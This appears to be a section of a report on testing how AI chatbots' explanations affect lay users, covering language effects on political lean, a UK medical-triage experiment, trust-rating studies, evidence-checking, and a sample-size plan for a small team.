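The wording of the prompt accounted for 88% of the variation in the neutral passages, even though every prompt was supposed to be neutral. Of the remaining 12%, about three-fifths came from the language and about a tenth from the model. Switching chatbots would not remove the effect of language, because all 11 models showed a similar pattern.

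No language was more conservative or more liberal on every topic. Two languages that were far apart on democracy could be close together on immigration, or their order could be reversed. A developer can't correct for this with one adjustment per language and has to test each topic in each language separately.

Part of the effect may come from translation. The researchers translated a set of short phrases only once, and a different translator might have chosen words with different overtones. To estimate the possible size of this effect, they swapped near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language. After correcting for chance, changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.16, changing the model by 0.09 and changing the language by 0.28. To explain the whole difference between languages, translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than changing a synonym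 did.

The classifier's scores agreed only moderately with human raters' scores on individual passages, but considerably better on averages for whole topics. Ten wordings were enough to show the overall pattern, with a reliability of 0.93 out of 1. For one model on one topic in one language, the reliability was only 0.40. Raising that to 0.80 would take about 60 wordings, by the standard formula for combining repeated measurements. A developer who wants to measure the political lean of a chatbot's Greek answers about immigration will therefore need dozens of versions of the question, written by Greek speakers.

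## Testing explanations on lay users

Checking an answer for accuracy or political lean doesn't show what a reader understood from it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a resident that studies link fluoride above 1.5 mg/L to lower IQ, and that the town plans to use 0.7 mg/L. If the resident concludes that the plan would lower children's IQ, the explanation has failed, even though every sentence was correct. Lay readers also tend to interpret findings more broadly than scientists do.

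Researchers can use a randomised experiment to test how an AI system's explanations affect lay users. They assign people by chance to the system or to their usual sources, give everyone the same task, and measure what people know, what they decide and how sure they feel. All three are worth measuring because a person can learn more and decide no better, or feel surer without learning anything.

Studies that test explanations can easily leave out a comparison group. *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* measured US students' misconceptions about flu vaccination and climate change before and after they used ChatGPT, but all 149 students who finished had used it. If misconceptions fall in a study like this, the cause may be ChatGPT, thinking about the subject, or answering the same questions twice.

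### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a full experiment of this kind with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

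The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice, and their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list.

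When given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users. Across all four groups, about 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The control group was significantly better at naming relevant conditions: its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

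The participants imagined an illness from a written description and were paid £2.25. Someone with real symptoms might try harder, or might panic. The NHS website is also a strong alternative, and a chatbot might compare better in a country without a similar site.

### Where the information got lost

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
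| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows happened partly because participants left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of this information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be. Doctors interview their patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

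The models made mistakes too. One recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The drop to the last row is larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed quite confident.

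An explainer could try to reduce both losses by asking for missing facts before it answers, and by ending with the most likely explanation and the reason for preferring it. If the question is about fluoride, it could ask how much the resident's water already contains. Bean and colleagues didn't test either change.

Developers will need detailed rules to score the conversations directly. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters judged conversations from this experiment using an instrument designed to assess doctors' communication skills. When a model failed to reply, one rater interpreted it as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

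### Exam questions and simulated patients

Experiments with people are slow, so developers would like a substitute. Bean and colleagues tried the two obvious ones, and neither worked.

The researchers picked 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a standard test built from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on a scenario's questions while the people who used it for that scenario scored below 20%.

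The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios would make it hard for real people to choose what to do, and did not predict at all which would make it hard for them to name a condition. A language model playing a patient may be too good at passing on what it has read.

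### What newer models might change

The participants took part between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Current models do well on similar tasks when tested without users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right level of urgency in 77.3% of 150 responses about breathing problems, compared with 70.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 63.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, the three models recommended too little urgency in 8% to 22% of responses. But no patients took part, and Bean and colleagues had already found that a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how its users will do.

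A more recent trial, reported in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), did involve patients. Between November 2025 and May 2026, US users of Google's health app prepared for a medical appointment with either one of two structured AI agents or a chatbot with minimal instructions. Because every group used AI, the trial can show whether the structure helps, but not whether patients would have prepared just as well with a search engine or a notepad.

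The 34.5% figure is probably too pessimistic for current chatbots, though the experiment would have to be repeated to find out by how much. Newer models may well ask better questions and give clearer conclusions, which is where the older ones fell short, but they still depend on what the user types.

### Trust ratings

Many studies ask people how much they trust a chatbot, which is easier than testing what they learned. Two German experiments published in 2026 show why the answers are hard to use. In both, participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a chatbot's explanation of the subject.

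In the first study, half of the 508 participants also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot (a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations) or how credible they found its information (about 0.12). Ratings of the chatbot's objectivity fell by about 0.2, which was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.3 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Over half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them changed the results little. People's existing attitude to chatbots affected their ratings far more than the disclaimer did.

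The explanation in this experiment was factually correct, so readers had no reason to trust it less, and the result does not show that disclaimers are useless. A good warning would lower trust in wrong explanations more than in right ones, and testing for that requires showing people both.

In the second experiment, 1,059 people saw the same explanation attributed either to the chatbot or to a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, they rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They also found the information more objective when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. Because the content was equivalent throughout, these differences came from the label and the presentation.

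Ratings also depend on who is reading. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. People who already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were familiar with ChatGPT or were younger found the claims and answers more credible. These differences between readers mattered more than any feature of the answers. Answers with a more positive tone and richer content also got higher credibility ratings, but ChatGPT's answers varied with what people typed, so the tone may not have caused the higher ratings. If a developer compares two chatbots' ratings without assigning users at random, any difference might only reflect who chose each chatbot.

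### Do people check the evidence?

Tests are more useful when they measure whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge eight claims with help from an AI fact-checker. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI's verdict was right for half of the claims. Participants saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could click to open two evidence documents. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

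| Explanation shown with the verdict | Used the verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| All participants | 73.4% | 35.7% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference, although people liked having one. They used the evidence most. About two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies the researchers cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on a chatbot's links to outside sources.

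Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI. That seems likely, but every participant had access, so the experiment can't show how many more would have accepted the wrong verdicts without it. Even with the evidence one click away, people used a wrong verdict more than a third of the time. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

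Participants who trusted the AI more used the evidence less, with a modest correlation of −0.29. The paper also reports that they followed the AI's advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), but it gives negative correlations between trust and following the advice within all three groups. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so I wouldn't rely on the finding about following advice.

### A water-quality system designed with residents

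Nakarmi, Diaz and colleagues worked with a community group in Newark, New Jersey, to build a system that answers questions about tap water. *Relevance is not enough* (2026) describes how residents and community leaders helped them define a measure called completeness. A complete answer contains the information a person needs to understand what a finding means for them, including what remains uncertain. For a lead reading, that means giving the number and explaining the legal limit, the possible health effects and the person's options.

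The system sorts each question by the kind of reasoning it needs. To answer a question about rules, for example, it needs the legal threshold and what that threshold means for the person asking. The system then looks for gaps in the documents it found and searches again to fill them. One model call writes the claims and their limits, and another rewrites them in the style of a caring neighbour or a city official.

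Two people rated 648 answers for completeness. Standard automatic relevance scores explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, so a developer might improve relevance without improving completeness. An AI grader's scores correlated at 0.41 with the human ratings, and training the grader on some of those ratings raised the correlation to 0.73.

The evidence that the design itself works is weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, average completeness was 0.60 for an ordinary system and about 0.75 for the full one, but the 0.60 comes from only four answers. The full system found gaps in 61 of 84 questions and filled them all in 45, yet its answers scored no higher than those from a simpler version that only filtered out irrelevant documents. The neighbour style made answers easier to read without making them less complete. Annotators rated the answers, so Nakarmi and colleagues haven't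 yet shown that the system helps residents understand their water better or changes their decisions about it.

### Several perspectives on a proposed law

*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that helps people read laws and bills about AI. Users can ask questions about a bill in a general mode or through one of five "lenses", such as civilian, policymaker or philosopher, and can open the passage behind each statement. The researchers tested the tool with 24 people aged 18 to 24 who knew little about the two laws they read, one on automated hiring tools and a proposed one on health chatbots. Each person used only the general mode for one law and could also use the lenses for the other. The researchers then hid the AI and asked participants five questions about the law, which they answered aloud.

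Most participants preferred having the lenses because they covered more issues in less time. Some thought more for themselves without them, and one worried that ready-made perspectives would sort issues into "buckets". When asked what they would change in the laws, people mostly raised practical points, such as what happens to data after a 60-day retention period. That question followed from one the system had suggested, so its suggestions influenced what people noticed.

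Citations increased trust among AI-Voyager's users, but they rarely opened them. One participant praised the citations as a way to cross-check and then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." In the fact-checking experiment, the evidence was just as easy to open, and nearly everyone opened it. The task may explain the difference, since the fact-checkers had to decide whether to rely on the AI, while AI-Voyager's users only had to explain a law. If so, a chatbot might get more people to check by asking them to confirm one important claim against its source before they act on it.

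Gaikwad and colleagues looked for themes in what participants said and did, but they didn't score participants' understanding. Both conditions used AI. The study is useful for finding problems in the design, but it can't show whether people understand a law better with several perspectives than with one, or than by reading the law themselves.

### A test plan for a small team

A small team can run a useful test in a few weeks. Suppose the team has built a chatbot that explains local policy questions, including fluoridation.

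1. Choose six questions that lay users really ask. Have two experts write the test items and agree on the answers before they see anything the system has written.
2. Try the whole procedure on about five people. Warren and colleagues did this and found that people were reading the evidence and ignoring the AI, so they changed the task.
3. Recruit people without training in the subject. Record what they already know and think about it, and how often they use chatbots.
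4. Assign each person at random to one of the six questions, and to either the system or their usual sources. Give everyone ten minutes.
5. Take the sources away, then ask the test items.
6. Score the answers without knowing which group they came from.
7. Save the conversations and check whether the facts people needed ever appeared in them. This shows whether the system failed to provide a fact or the user failed to take it in.

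The comparison group should be free to use anything except the system being tested. Many participants will see AI summaries in their search results, which is fine because the team wants to know whether its system improves on what people do now. The team should record what they used.

| Outcome | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What do studies show about IQ at 0.7 mg/L? (Lowers it / no effect / experts disagree) | Share of ten items correct |
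| Decision | A town's well water naturally contains 1.6 mg/L. Does it need to add fluoride to reach the recommended level? | Correct or not |
| Confidence | How sure are you of that answer, from 0 to 100%? | Average confidence minus the share correct |

The decision item needs a right answer, so "Would you vote for fluoridation?" is unsuitable, though the team can ask it separately to see whether the system shifts people's attitudes. The confidence score can reveal harm that the other two scores miss. If the comparison group gets 43% of decisions right and is 55% sure on average, it is overconfident by 12 points. If the system's users get 50% right but are 80% sure on average, they have learned something but are overconfident by 30 points.

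The number of people depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. If *p*₁ is the share of correct decisions expected in the comparison group and *p*₂ the share hoped for with the system, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Bean and colleagues' 43% is a reasonable starting value for *p*₁ until the team has its own.

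| Improvement to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| From 43% to 63% | 94 |
| From 43% to 58% | 171 |
| From 43% to 53% | 388 |
| From 43% to 48% | 1,552 |

A small team could aim for the second row. If one person in ten drops out, it would need to recruit 190 per group, or 380 in total. At £9 an hour, the rate Warren and colleagues paid, 380 sessions of 20 minutes would cost £1,140 plus the recruitment platform's fees. This sample would also be large enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in the knowledge score. However, it would leave only about 28 people per group for each of the six questions, too few to show which topics the system explains well.

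Researchers should choose their main outcome and publish their plan before they collect data, so that they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. They should also report how many people dropped out of each group. If frustrated users leave the chatbot group early, the results from those who remain will make the system look better than it is.

If a study with 171 people per group finds no difference between the system and a search engine, the system could still be noticeably better or worse, because the confidence interval would extend about 10 points on either side of the estimate.
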